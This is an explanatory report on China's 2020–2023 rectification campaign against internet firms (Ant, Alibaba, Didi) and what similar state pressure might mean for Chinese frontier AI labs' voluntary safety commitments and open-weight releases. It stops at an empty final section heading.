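# How state pressure might reshape the safety commitments of Chinese AI labs

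## What is a rectification campaign, and which AI labs are in question?

Between 2020 and 2023 the Chinese government used compulsory meetings, investigations, fines and long periods of supervised self-correction to make the country's largest internet companies change how they did business. Officials called this process rectification. AI developers have begun to face some of the same treatment. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI services, summoned seven of them in September 2026. Sustained pressure of this kind might push China's frontier labs, which train general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability, to manage severe risks. These are risks of mass harm, for example from AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks or from an AI system escaping human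 control. The pressure might also lead the labs to stop publishing their models or to avoid international safety work.

The answer matters outside China because many people elsewhere run Chinese models. Most of the leading labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) attributes 17.1% of all downloads from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, to Chinese developers in the year to August 2025, and 15.8% to American developers. The Chinese models are also of high quality. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) predicted that it would become the world's top open-weight model as soon as the company posted the weights.

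A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them, so it has to test for dangerous abilities before release. In China such testing is largely up to the lab. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) was still recommending in mid-2026 that regulators make evaluations for catastrophic risk compulsory. The labs' safety commitments, their public promises to test for, limit or disclose risks, are voluntary.

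### Rectification and routine regulation

A rectification campaign is an intensive, time-limited drive in which Chinese authorities order companies to correct specific faults and check that they have done so. Its basic tool is the summons (*yuetan*), a compulsory meeting where regulators, without going through a court, tell a company what to change.

English-language writers often call the 2020–2023 episode a "tech crackdown". A Leiden University lecturer objected to both words in DigiChina (2023), a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy. "Tech" was too broad, since robotics, semiconductors and business software went almost untouched, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the most intense year. "Crackdown" was misleading because officials did not want to eliminate the platforms, and policy documents kept stressing how much the country's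 development depended on them. Private tutoring was the exception, and the state all but abolished it. "Crackdown" also suggests a later return to normal, while the lecturer expected the new approach to last.

Other specialists in the forum doubted that there had been a single campaign. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China described a set of separate regulatory overhauls under one vague slogan, the "disorderly expansion of capital". A fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute distinguished censorship drives from technology regulation, because the two merely happened at the same time. The same difficulty arises with AI, because the CAC handles both censorship and data protection, and an outsider can easily mistake an ordinary content sweep for a change of policy.

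Routine regulation is continuous. A public AI service must complete a filing before it launches in China, which means registering the model and passing a security assessment. Summonses are also routine. In 2025, local branches of the CAC summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). That is about eleven summonses for every operator fined, so a summons alone is weak evidence of how much trouble a company is in.

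A campaign adds a theme, a deadline and a follow-up check. Small campaigns never stopped. In September 2025 the CAC opened a two-month drive against content that stirs up hostility, and a day later it announced penalties for ByteDance's news platform Toutiao and Alibaba's browser company UCWeb (Insurance Journal, *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba’s Platforms Over Content Violations*, 2025). Other actions fall short of a campaign but resemble one. In June 2026 three agencies summoned seven travel platforms together and demanded that they rectify deceptive train-ticket sales and privacy violations (Caixin, *Regulators Summon Trip.com, Meituan Over Train Ticket Sales Practices*, 2026).

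### The usual sequence

A large campaign usually starts with a political signal, such as a speech or a slogan, that shows agencies their leaders want action. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly belittled China's financial establishment. According to von Carnap and Tan's *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, 14 ministries and agencies launched a drive against online business practices the same day, under the name Operation Cyber Sword. The speech did not cause everything that followed, because 14 agencies could not have prepared a joint operation in a day. The Leiden lecturer also notes that a 2019 State Council agenda had already outlined many of the later measures.

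Regulators then summon companies. In April 2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the internet regulator and the tax authority called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to investigate themselves and report back, according to Asia Economy's *Chinese Government Tightens Regulations on Internet Companies*. That July, the industry ministry told 25 companies to find and correct their own mistakes as part of a six-month campaign, according to Kim's *China summons 25 big tech firms including Alibaba and Tencent*.

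If officials suspect a more serious problem, they open an investigation, which can harm the company long before it ends, as when the ride-hailing company Didi disappeared from app stores during its cybersecurity review. Officials then impose penalties, mostly fines, and can penalize individuals as well as companies. The action against Toutiao and UCWeb included discipline for the staff responsible. In another platform case, SAMR fined the companies' legal representatives 19.7 million yuan on top of the corporate penalties, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. After the penalty, a company is supposed to keep inspecting itself and reporting what it has fixed, although in the two 2021 cases this self-inspection began with the summons.

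In the last step, officials declare the rectification complete. In January 2023 Guo Shuqing, then head of the banking regulator, said that the rectification of big platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete". A Peterson Institute fellow warned DigiChina's readers against celebrating. Guo could speak only for finance, and the CAC and SAMR had announced nothing similar. The next stage was "normalized supervision", meaning permanently closer oversight.

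In March 2021 the CAC summoned 11 companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, over deepfakes and voice software that had not gone through a safety assessment (The Vibes' *China summons tech giants over internet security* (2021)). An investigation followed the summonses of September 2026. According to reporting by The Information, relayed by Stan, the CAC began questioning staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data that may have reached the American AI company Anthropic. It had not decided on any penalty when the story appeared. Stan describes no deadline and no order for the whole industry to inspect itself. On that evidence, the labs have faced a summons and an investigation, but not yet a rectification campaign.

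### What each body can do to a company

- The CAC decides whether an AI service may launch to the Chinese public, polices the data that leaves the country, and can penalise a company or order it to withdraw a product without going to court.
- SAMR enforces the laws on monopoly, unfair competition and online commerce, and can investigate companies, fine them and order them to change their conduct.
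- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls on technology, and in October 2026 it proposed that developers obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, can prohibit a foreign takeover, as it did in April 2026 with Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.
- TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, cannot punish anyone, but it writes the criteria that a model has to meet in its pre-launch assessment.
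- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models, publishes findings and convenes industry pledges, and so can embarrass a lab without being able to stop it.

MOFCOM's proposal is a draft. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the alarm about it was overblown, since the text provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. They also reported the view that its real target may be sales like that of Manus. CAICT's tests can be quite specific. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk, based partly on how often an amateur could get complete attack code out of them.

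State bodies can also act from inside a company. Some hold "golden shares" in internet platforms, stakes that can give them a board seat and influence over content.

### The labs

| Lab | Ownership | Main models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private; founder Liang Wenfeng has control; state and industrial investors since 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Open |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Publicly traded group | Qwen4-Max | Flagship closed; smaller Qwen4 models due to open |
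| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Private; Alibaba and Tencent among its backers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, GLM) | Tsinghua University spin-off; technology companies and state entities among its backers | GLM-5.4 | Open for the 2025 models; GLM-5.4 unconfirmed |
| MiniMax | Start-up | MiniMax-M series | Some open in 2025 |
| ByteDance | Private group, owner of TikTok | Doubao | Some smaller models open in 2025 |
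| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed nonprofit | Intern series | Open in 2025 |

The last column changes quickly. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba had started releasing weights for its top models only three months earlier. August's Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max line with downloadable weights, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

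Moonshot, by contrast, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that V4.1-Flash would replace the larger V4-Pro until V4.1-Pro is ready. It offers the October update under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 also came out in November, with new visual abilities, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026).

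Several of these labs are national champions in the loose sense that the state favours them as a way to advance national goals, whether or not they hold a formal title. DeepSeek shows how a lab can become one. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it grew out of a hedge fund with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after its V3 model had drawn wide attention. They also mention reports that some DeepSeek executives then came under travel restrictions.

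DeepSeek took state money in 2026. Its second funding round raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL put in the most, China Mobile and China Telecom also took part, and state capital reportedly supplied 27% of the total, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the figures. The investors got no votes with their money. They bought into a holding partnership that Liang controls, according to Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. In the first round, only the national AI fund invested outside such a partnership, and its 980 million yuan was under 2% of the total. The state's shareholding therefore gives officials little formal leverage over DeepSeek, and they would have to rely on their powers as regulators to change what it does.

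Several of the old campaign's targets are also active in today's AI industry. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the 34 companies at the April 2021 meeting, and both now build frontier models. Tencent and Meituan also attended, and both are investors in DeepSeek. The people who decide how a lab answers a summons may well have answered one before. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no such history of their own.

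### Three meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and official titles seldom make clear which is meant. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and its Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services both have *anquan* in their Chinese titles, though the English translations differ. When a regulator praises a lab's work on *anquan*, or orders more of it, the word can refer to any of three things.

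Content security is the requirement that a model's outputs stay within legal and political limits, and it has the most concrete rules. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights, among other things. TC260's Basic Security Requirements turn these requirements into 31 categories of risk with set criteria for testing. A lab that fails the assessment cannot launch its service to the public.

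The September 2026 investigation falls under data and national security, which covers information or technology that might end up in the wrong hands, especially foreign ones. Anthropic had accused the seven labs of secretly relaying their customers' requests through its model Claude to harvest the answers, about 190 million exchanges in all. More than 151 million of those were Alibaba's, but the CAC concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, attributed this to the examples Anthropic had given for those two. On this account, the regulator was concerned about Chinese users' data reaching an American company, not about whether any of the models was dangerous.

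Severe risks are the newest use and the least covered by law. Chinese authorities do treat them as serious in official documents. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and TC260's governance framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the framework is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues judge that existing regulation deals mainly with content and ordinary security harms. A model could therefore refuse every forbidden political question in its assessment and still help someone make a pathogen.

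Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require a frontier safety policy, a published plan in which a lab ties specific safeguards to specific levels of dangerous capability. The nearest Chinese template came from Shanghai AI Lab and the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer adds protections and oversight before continuing, and "red lines", at which the developer may have to halt development or withhold release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread.

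## How did the 2020–2023 campaign against internet companies work?

The three largest fines of the campaign, totaling about 33 billion yuan, fell on Alibaba, the ride-hailing company Didi and Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate. The central bank and three other financial regulators led the case against Ant, SAMR led the one against Alibaba, and the CAC led the one against Didi. The agencies used different laws, moved at different speeds and differed widely in how much of their reasoning they published. The CAC, which summoned the AI labs in 2026, published the least.

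### Ant: a cancelled listing and a supervised restructuring

Ant was best known for Alipay, a payments app with more than a billion users, but by 2020 it earned more from lending than from payments. Kwan's *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China* puts small loans at 39.4% of Ant's revenue in the first half of that year. Ant had arranged about 1.73 trillion yuan of outstanding consumer loans and another 422 billion yuan for small businesses. It lent only 2% of that money at its own risk. Partner banks and investors supplied the rest, and Ant collected fees for finding and assessing the borrowers.

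Officials had tried to limit Ant's lending before. In December 2017 they restricted the sale of securities backed by small loans, which Ant had used to raise money. Ant sold fewer of them and made joint loans with banks instead, so its lending kept growing. In September 2020 the central bank drafted rules that would make companies like Ant put their financial businesses into a holding company supervised by the central bank. The securities regulator, meanwhile, wanted a big domestic listing and approved Ant's in about two months.

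Jack Ma gave his speech on 24 October, between these two policies. He attacked the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, and accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality because they lent against collateral. On 2 November the four financial regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives. That night the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of every joint loan. Ant was funding about 2% of its total lending itself.

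The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the summons and a "significant change" in the regulatory environment, and Ant postponed the Hong Kong listing. Trading was due to start on 5 November, and the sale would have raised about $35 billion. The new lending rule was still a draft open for comment, but its publication was enough to make the prospectus investors had relied on out of date.

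The regulators stopped Ant's listing within a few days, but reorganising the company took years. When they summoned Ant again on 26 December, they criticised its governance, evasion of rules, exclusion of rivals and treatment of consumers. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* lists their five demands. Ant had to return to its origins in payments, get a licence for credit reporting, form a financial holding company, correct its lending, insurance and wealth management, and run its securities business within the rules. The regulators left Ant to write the plan and timetable for meeting these demands.

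Ant set up a team that wrote the plan "under the guidance of" the regulators, who presented the result after a third summons in April 2021. The translation in Caixin's *What Regulators Want From Ant Group* (2021) is much more specific than the December list. Ant had to disconnect its two loan products, Huabei and Jiebei, from Alipay, where they were built into the payment screen. It also had to shrink Yu'e Bao, its large money-market fund. The central bank promised to keep services running normally for the public throughout.

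Seventeen days later the same regulators summoned 13 more companies, including Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Didi. Fortune reported that the regulators imposed many of the same requirements on these companies, such as holding companies and an end to "improper links" between payments and other financial products. The regulators had made a plan negotiated with one company the standard for its competitors without a new statute.

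The fine came last, in July 2023, some 32 months after the first summons. It was 7.123 billion yuan, including confiscated income. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) lists the grounds, which included corporate governance, consumer protection, money-laundering controls and the sale of funds. It is unclear how officials settled on the sum. Reuters, carried by Daily Sabah, had reported a figure of about 5 billion yuan in April and later at least 8 billion. Ant announced that it had finished its rectification, though it was still waiting for its holding-company licence. In the same announcement, the regulators said they were moving from concentrated rectification to "normalised supervision" of platforms' financial businesses.

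### Alibaba: a fine with published reasons

Alibaba's offence dated back to at least 2015. It had pressed merchants to sell on its platforms and not on those of its rivals, a practice known in China as "choose one from two". Its main rival, JD.com, complained to regulators that year and sued in 2017. The authorities did little until December 2020, when the Communist Party's annual economic conference made stronger antitrust enforcement one of eight priorities for the coming year. SAMR opened its investigation of Alibaba on 24 December.

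The maximum fine Alibaba faced depended on which of three laws regulators used. *Enforcing Anti-Monopoly Law Against Big Tech in China* (Lu and Zhang, 2021) compares them. The E-Commerce Law capped fines at 2 million yuan and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law at 3 million. The Anti-Monopoly Law allowed fines of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales, but SAMR first had to define a market and prove that Alibaba dominated it, which is slow and expensive. China had never used this law against a leading internet platform.

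Alibaba argued that the relevant market was online retail by businesses, excluding sales by private individuals. According to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, SAMR spent 16 paragraphs rejecting this because a platform provides the same service to both kinds of seller. In that wider market, Alibaba's share of the ten main platforms' revenue fell from 86% in 2015 to 71% in 2019. Alibaba could have cited the decline as a sign of growing competition, but it gave up its right to respond or ask for a hearing, and no outsider ever tested SAMR's reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* points out that SAMR announced the penalty four days after sending its objections on 6 April 2021.

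SAMR had detailed evidence. It found that Alibaba monitored what merchants did on other platforms and punished those who broke exclusivity by ranking them lower in search results or shutting them out of promotions.

SAMR based the fine on Alibaba's 2019 sales inside China, 455.712 billion yuan. Each percentage point was therefore worth about 4.557 billion yuan, and the law allowed anything from that amount up to 45.571 billion. SAMR chose 4%:

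455.712 billion × 0.04 = 18.228 billion yuan

This was a record for a Chinese antitrust case but only 40% of the maximum. According to Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly*, SAMR weighed the nature, extent and duration of the conduct, as the law requires. Those factors guide an official's judgment but don't determine an exact figure, so a company in Alibaba's position could hardly have predicted the 4%, even if it knew the range of possible fines.

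Alibaba could easily afford the fine, which was less than half a percent of its December 2020 market value of 4.12 trillion yuan. Executives told investors that it would not materially affect the business. Uncertainty may have cost shareholders more. Lu and Zhang calculate that Alibaba's New York share price fell 13% between the start of the investigation and the day before the penalty, although other news, including Ant's troubles, also affected the price.

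Along with the penalty, SAMR gave Alibaba "administrative guidance" that went well beyond exclusive dealing. Its 16 points covered search algorithms, merchant fees, personal data, complaints, staff training and merger notifications. They also included an instruction to open Alibaba's data and payment resources to others. SAMR wanted a report on the offence within 15 days, a rectification plan by 30 April and a compliance report by 31 December each year for three years. It only recommended that Alibaba publish anything about its compliance, so most of what the company reported about itself went to the regulator alone.

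SAMR closed the case on 30 August 2024. *Alibaba completes rectification under guidance of top market regulator* (Global Times, 2024) reports that the agency found three years of rectification had achieved positive results. The Edge Malaysia (2024) carried Bloomberg's interpretation that Beijing also wanted to signal support for the internet sector. SAMR had supervised the rectification itself, so its notice is better evidence that officials were satisfied than of how merchants fared.

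### Didi: a review two days after the listing

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. It had 377 million active users in China and detailed records of where they travelled. Weeks earlier, the CAC had reportedly suggested that Didi delay the listing and examine its data security first. Didi was under no public order to wait, and it went ahead.

The CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi on 2 July and barred the company from registering new users while it lasted. App stores then removed 26 Didi apps on official orders, according to South China Morning Post's *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe*. Existing customers could still order rides, but within a month Didi had lost about $38 billion in market value. On 5 July the CAC opened reviews of two truck-booking services and a recruitment site whose parent companies had also just listed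 in the United States.

The rules the CAC relied on did not fit the Didi case well. DigiChina's *CAC Announces 'Cybersecurity Review' of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) notes that the 2020 review measures dealt mainly with the network products and services that operators of critical infrastructure buy. The measures also let authorities examine products and services that might affect national security, which gave the CAC some basis for acting. But the review had already been under way for eight days when, on 10 July, the CAC published a draft that expressly required any company with data on more than a million users to undergo a review before listing abroad.

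A year later, on 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan. It also fined the founder, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the corporate fine at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the 5% ceiling in the Personal Information Protection Law. SAMR fined Alibaba a similar percentage under a ceiling twice as high, so the CAC's fine was much closer to the legal maximum.

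The CAC explained the fine in a short decision and a set of questions and answers, which cited laws including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and accused Didi of feigning compliance. It said national security prevented it from explaining fully. In The Wire China's *China's Tech Rectification* (2023), the Leiden lecturer Rogier Creemers argues that the agency seems to have applied the law retroactively. The misconduct it cited went back to 2015, three years before drafting of the relevant legislation began and six years before the legislation was published. Companies can learn which conduct to avoid from SAMR's Alibaba decision, but the main lesson of the Didi decision is that they should not disregard a warning from the CAC, even an informal one.

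Didi accepted the decision in full and promised a thorough self-inspection. It had already left the New York exchange in June. The CAC did not say when it would restore the apps, and Didi could not register new customers until January 2023, six months after the decision. Regulators did not issue a public verdict on its return like SAMR's notice on Alibaba.

### Rival explanations

Most accounts attribute the campaign to policy goals, the pursuit of political control, or changes within the bureaucracy. These explanations are partly compatible, but they lead to different expectations about which companies officials will pursue next and how harshly.

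Creemers (2023) argues in *The Great Rectification* that the campaign pursued six policy goals: managing macroeconomic risk, maintaining content control, addressing social concerns, correcting market imbalances, limiting foreign risks and supporting technological development. The three cases closely match three of these goals. Ant's borrowed money was a macroeconomic risk, Alibaba's exclusivity was a market imbalance, and Didi's New York listing was a foreign risk. The worry about Ant also had a recent precedent. Creemers noted in DigiChina that investors, many of them ordinary people, lost about 800 billion yuan when China's peer-to-peer lending industry collapsed.

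This account explains why the campaign was so broad, and why regulators made Tencent and JD.com restructure although neither had anything to do with Jack Ma. It also explains why so many of the demands were ordinary: many of the "new" rules for financial technology already applied to banks, and those on delivery drivers came from existing labour law. It explains the timing less well, because Alibaba's exclusivity was already a market imbalance in 2015, and Ant's lending was as risky in the summer of 2020, when the securities regulator was approving its listing, as it was that November. The account's six goals are also broad enough to fit almost any intervention after the fact, which limits their use for prediction.

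The political explanation best fits the events that the policy explanation accounts for poorly. Ma insulted the regulators, and they summoned him nine days later. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi Jinping personally halted Ant's listing. Didi ignored a warning, and the CAC's language about feigned compliance reads like a rebuke for disobedience. Kwan suspects that the campaign's real purpose was to protect state-owned companies and tighten control of private ones. Kwan argues that state banks gained the most from Ant's restructuring and that antitrust enforcement did not target them.

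However, a wish to humble powerful founders does not explain how SAMR handled Alibaba, which Ma had also founded and which SAMR could have fined two and a half times as much. It also doesn't explain why 13 financial businesses were summoned in April 2021, since most of their founders had not quarrelled publicly with anyone. Creemers accepts that the political reading is partly true but asks what the Party wanted control *for*, and the answer depends on its policy aims. In practice, the two explanations differ most on how safe an obedient company is. A company that keeps quiet and follows informal advice should be fairly safe if the offence was insubordination, but if the motive was policy, it will still get a summons when its product creates a risk, as Tencent did.

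The third explanation starts in March 2018, when the leadership reorganised more than eighty central and state departments. Before then, three agencies shared antitrust enforcement, and the one responsible for abuse of dominance had a team of about a dozen people. The reorganisation put all antitrust enforcement under SAMR. In finance, it merged the banking and insurance regulators and gave the central bank more power to write rules, but several agencies could still obstruct one another. In data security, it made the CAC the single authority and placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee.

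These differences match how the cases unfolded. Divided financial regulators first approved Ant's listing and then cancelled it. SAMR, unified but still an ordinary government body with a tradition of following procedure, took three and a half months and published its reasons. The CAC, which needed nobody's agreement and did not face the disclosure duties of a normal administrative agency, moved within two days and explained little. By comparison, responsibility for protecting platform workers stayed scattered, and political signals produced much less enforcement there.

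But this is only one major case per agency, and the match could be partly coincidence. The reorganisation also explains little about when officials use their new powers. SAMR had its antitrust authority for more than two years before it acted against Alibaba, and all three structures were still in place when the campaign eased. Creemers adds a simpler bureaucratic motive, that SAMR was a new agency and could use competition cases to win attention, money and staff. It did gain a higher-ranking anti-monopoly bureau in November 2021 and about a quarter more antitrust staff the following year.

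Zhang's model helps explain the campaign's timing. China's top leaders hold great power but know little about particular industries, so they depend on regulators for information. While the leaders are promoting growth, regulators avoid upsetting successful companies and pass few complaints upwards. Companies lobby for continued leniency, and censorship suppresses public criticism. Problems accumulate until they threaten stability and the leaders intervene. Every agency then tries to show its zeal, and the courts are too weak to restrain them. Under this model, the years of tolerance and the sudden crackdown have the same cause. The model fits JD.com's long-ignored complaints well, and it implies that companies can infer little from a quiet period about what regulators will tolerate later.

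No single explanation covers all three cases, but the explanations can be combined. Policy concerns, most of which had already appeared in official documents, determined which businesses were vulnerable. Political signals, and in two cases a company's open defiance, determined when officials acted. The structure of the responsible agency shaped how predictable and well reasoned its treatment of companies was. The evidence is weakest for the political explanation, because it depends on anonymous accounts of decisions by top leaders.

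### Why the campaign eased and which powers remained

Officials relaxed the pressure gradually. They resumed approving new video games in April 2022 after a long freeze. In December, officials promised to support platform companies at the annual economic conference, and regulators let Ant raise 10.5 billion yuan for its consumer finance business. In January 2023, as Didi returned, the Party secretary of Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, promised regulation "with forgiveness and prudence". In a statement that month on platform finance at 14 companies, Guo Shuqing said a few problems remained (Fan 2023, *Supervision set to guide platforms*).

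The economy was the most pressing reason to ease the campaign. Three years of zero-Covid controls had slowed growth, and the leadership needed private companies to invest and hire. A Rhodium Group analyst wrote in DigiChina that growth in new hiring at the top platform companies had fallen 50% year on year in December 2021, during a global boom in technology jobs. Creemers estimated that Chinese platforms had lost around $1.5 trillion in market value. Some insiders also seem to have doubted the method. On 3 January 2023, a professor invited by the national legislature told lawmakers that stifling platforms held back the digital economy.

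American export controls gave Beijing another reason to ease the campaign. An adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing in the same forum, argued that Beijing now needed everyone's help to develop advanced chips and AI under US restrictions. Alibaba and Baidu had been investing in both, which made it more useful for the state to work with them than to punish them. The adviser also thought the campaign had partly succeeded, because executives now understood what Beijing would not accept.

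It is hard to tell whether officials wound down the campaign because the economy needed it or because they thought the work was done, but the dates help a little. Regulators stopped opening high-profile cases but continued the old ones. The financial regulators fined Ant six months after Guo's statement, and SAMR collected all three of Alibaba's annual reports before it issued its closing notice. The economy seems to have influenced whether officials opened big cases more than whether they finished them.

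Regulators kept their new powers after the campaign ended. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, let the CAC regulate how companies handle data and impose heavy fines. It also gained the power to review companies' plans to list abroad. A revised Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2022. Large financial technology companies now need a holding company that regulators supervise much as they do a bank. In January 2023, the central bank's head of financial markets described "normalized supervision" as better rules, stronger oversight of technology and "zero tolerance" for illegal financial activity, along with financial support for platforms.

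A Trivium China analyst noted at the time that SAMR had signalled it would go easy on enforcement, and that nobody yet knew how the government would supervise recommendation algorithms. The relaxed period was over by January 2025, according to Caixin's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025). Regulators were again examining platforms' pricing, algorithms and treatment of workers, and had begun to rectify "refund only" policies.

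## How did the targeted companies change?

Most of the changes that lasted were narrow. Alibaba had to stop making merchants choose between its platforms and its rivals', Jack Ma gave up control of Ant, and state bodies took board seats at a few businesses that publish content. Broader changes were less durable. Alibaba and Tencent cut back on buying other companies and then resumed, and both pledged billions in support of a political slogan that soon mattered much less in policymaking.

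### Merchants and acquisitions

SAMR punished Alibaba for exclusivity, and later in 2021 it fined the food-delivery company Meituan about $530 million for the same practice. Zhao, in *Regulating big tech in China*, puts the fine at 3% of Meituan's domestic sales.

The ban was fairly easy to police. Merchants know when a platform demotes them for selling elsewhere, and JD.com, which had complained since 2015, had a strong incentive to report a relapse. The main public evidence that Alibaba complied is still SAMR's own 2024 verdict, but the company's accounts are consistent with it. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) estimate in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margin by 7% to 9%. A platform that can no longer lock merchants in has to compete for them, which should lower its margin. But Alibaba was already losing market share before the case, and that would also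 have lowered its margin.

The campaign ended one abuse that officials had named, but platforms kept other ways of putting pressure on merchants, and it did not settle how much power platforms should have over the shops that depend on them. According to ProMarket, the government has intervened against price wars in a wide range of industries since July 2025, and the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since that October, has an article on platforms that compel merchants "or covertly force" them. Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025) reports that SAMR promised in December 2025 to continue routine supervision of the big platforms and to look more closely at harmful competitive practices.

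Before the campaign, Alibaba and Tencent were among the most important investors in China. Fortune (2022) puts Tencent's portfolio at an estimated $259 billion in 2021 and Alibaba's at $26 billion. Companies must notify the antitrust authority, SAMR, of large mergers, but the platforms had often not done so. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2022) reports that SAMR penalised more than 100 failures to notify in 2021, over 80 of them involving platform companies.

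The fines for unreported deals were tiny. KrASIA's *China’s new anti-monopoly bureau fines major tech enterprises for M&A deals* describes one batch of 43 deals, dating back as far as 2012, for which SAMR charged the legal maximum of 500,000 yuan each. Tencent had 13 of these cases, for a total of about 6.5 million yuan, and Alibaba had 11. Alibaba's exclusivity fine was more than 3,000 times what it paid for its unreported deals.

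The companies nevertheless retreated far more than such fines could explain. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department the following month. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues) lists both moves alongside the fines on Alibaba and Meituan, although neither was a penalty. It also finds that the platforms made markedly fewer venture investments in the year after SAMR's platform guidelines took effect in February 2021. In March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six business units. *Lessons Learned from China's Crackdown on Big Tech Companies* (Heeks, 2023) interprets this partly as a signal that the company did not want to build an empire.

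By June 2025 this restraint had ended, and Alibaba and Tencent were leading a new round of deals, as the title of Bloomberg Law's *China Tech Firms Ramp Up M&A Deals With the Blessing of Beijing* (2025) suggests. Officials had never set a limit on how much a platform could buy. Companies had inferred from the general mood that buying was unwise, and when the mood improved they drew the opposite conclusion.

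### Jack Ma's votes

Ma controlled Ant through two partnerships, Junhan and Junao, which together held more than half of Ant's shares. A single company was the general partner of both and had the power to vote their shares. An agreement with that company's other shareholders gave Ma control over those votes.

Ant dismantled this arrangement in January 2023. According to Alibaba's stock exchange filing, *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders’ Voting Structure* (2023), Ma and the other shareholders would end their agreement, and Junhan would get a new general partner. Five people would hold equal stakes in each of the two general partners, and Ma would be one of the ten owners. Shareholders' economic interests would not change. According to The Vibes' *Jack Ma to cede control of China's Ant Group*, Ma had indirectly controlled 53.46% of Ant's shares and was left with 6.2% of the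 votes.

The filing presents the change as Ant's own decision. The regulators had criticised Ant's governance in December 2020, but none of the five demands they published at the time concerned Ma's votes. They may have asked for the change privately, or Ant may have guessed what would please them. Either way, the change is much harder to reverse than a promise of better governance, because Ma could regain control only through new agreements with the other owners.

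Martin Miszerak, a lecturer at Renmin Business School, argues in Asia Times that Jack Ma's loss of control over Ant was probably the most important change in corporate governance of the campaign, and that it hurt confidence well beyond Ant. Other founders could see that the state was able to deprive the country's best-known entrepreneur of control over a company he had built. Miszerak also notes that Ant bought back shares in July 2023 at a valuation 70% below the $313 billion implied by its cancelled listing.

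### Golden shares

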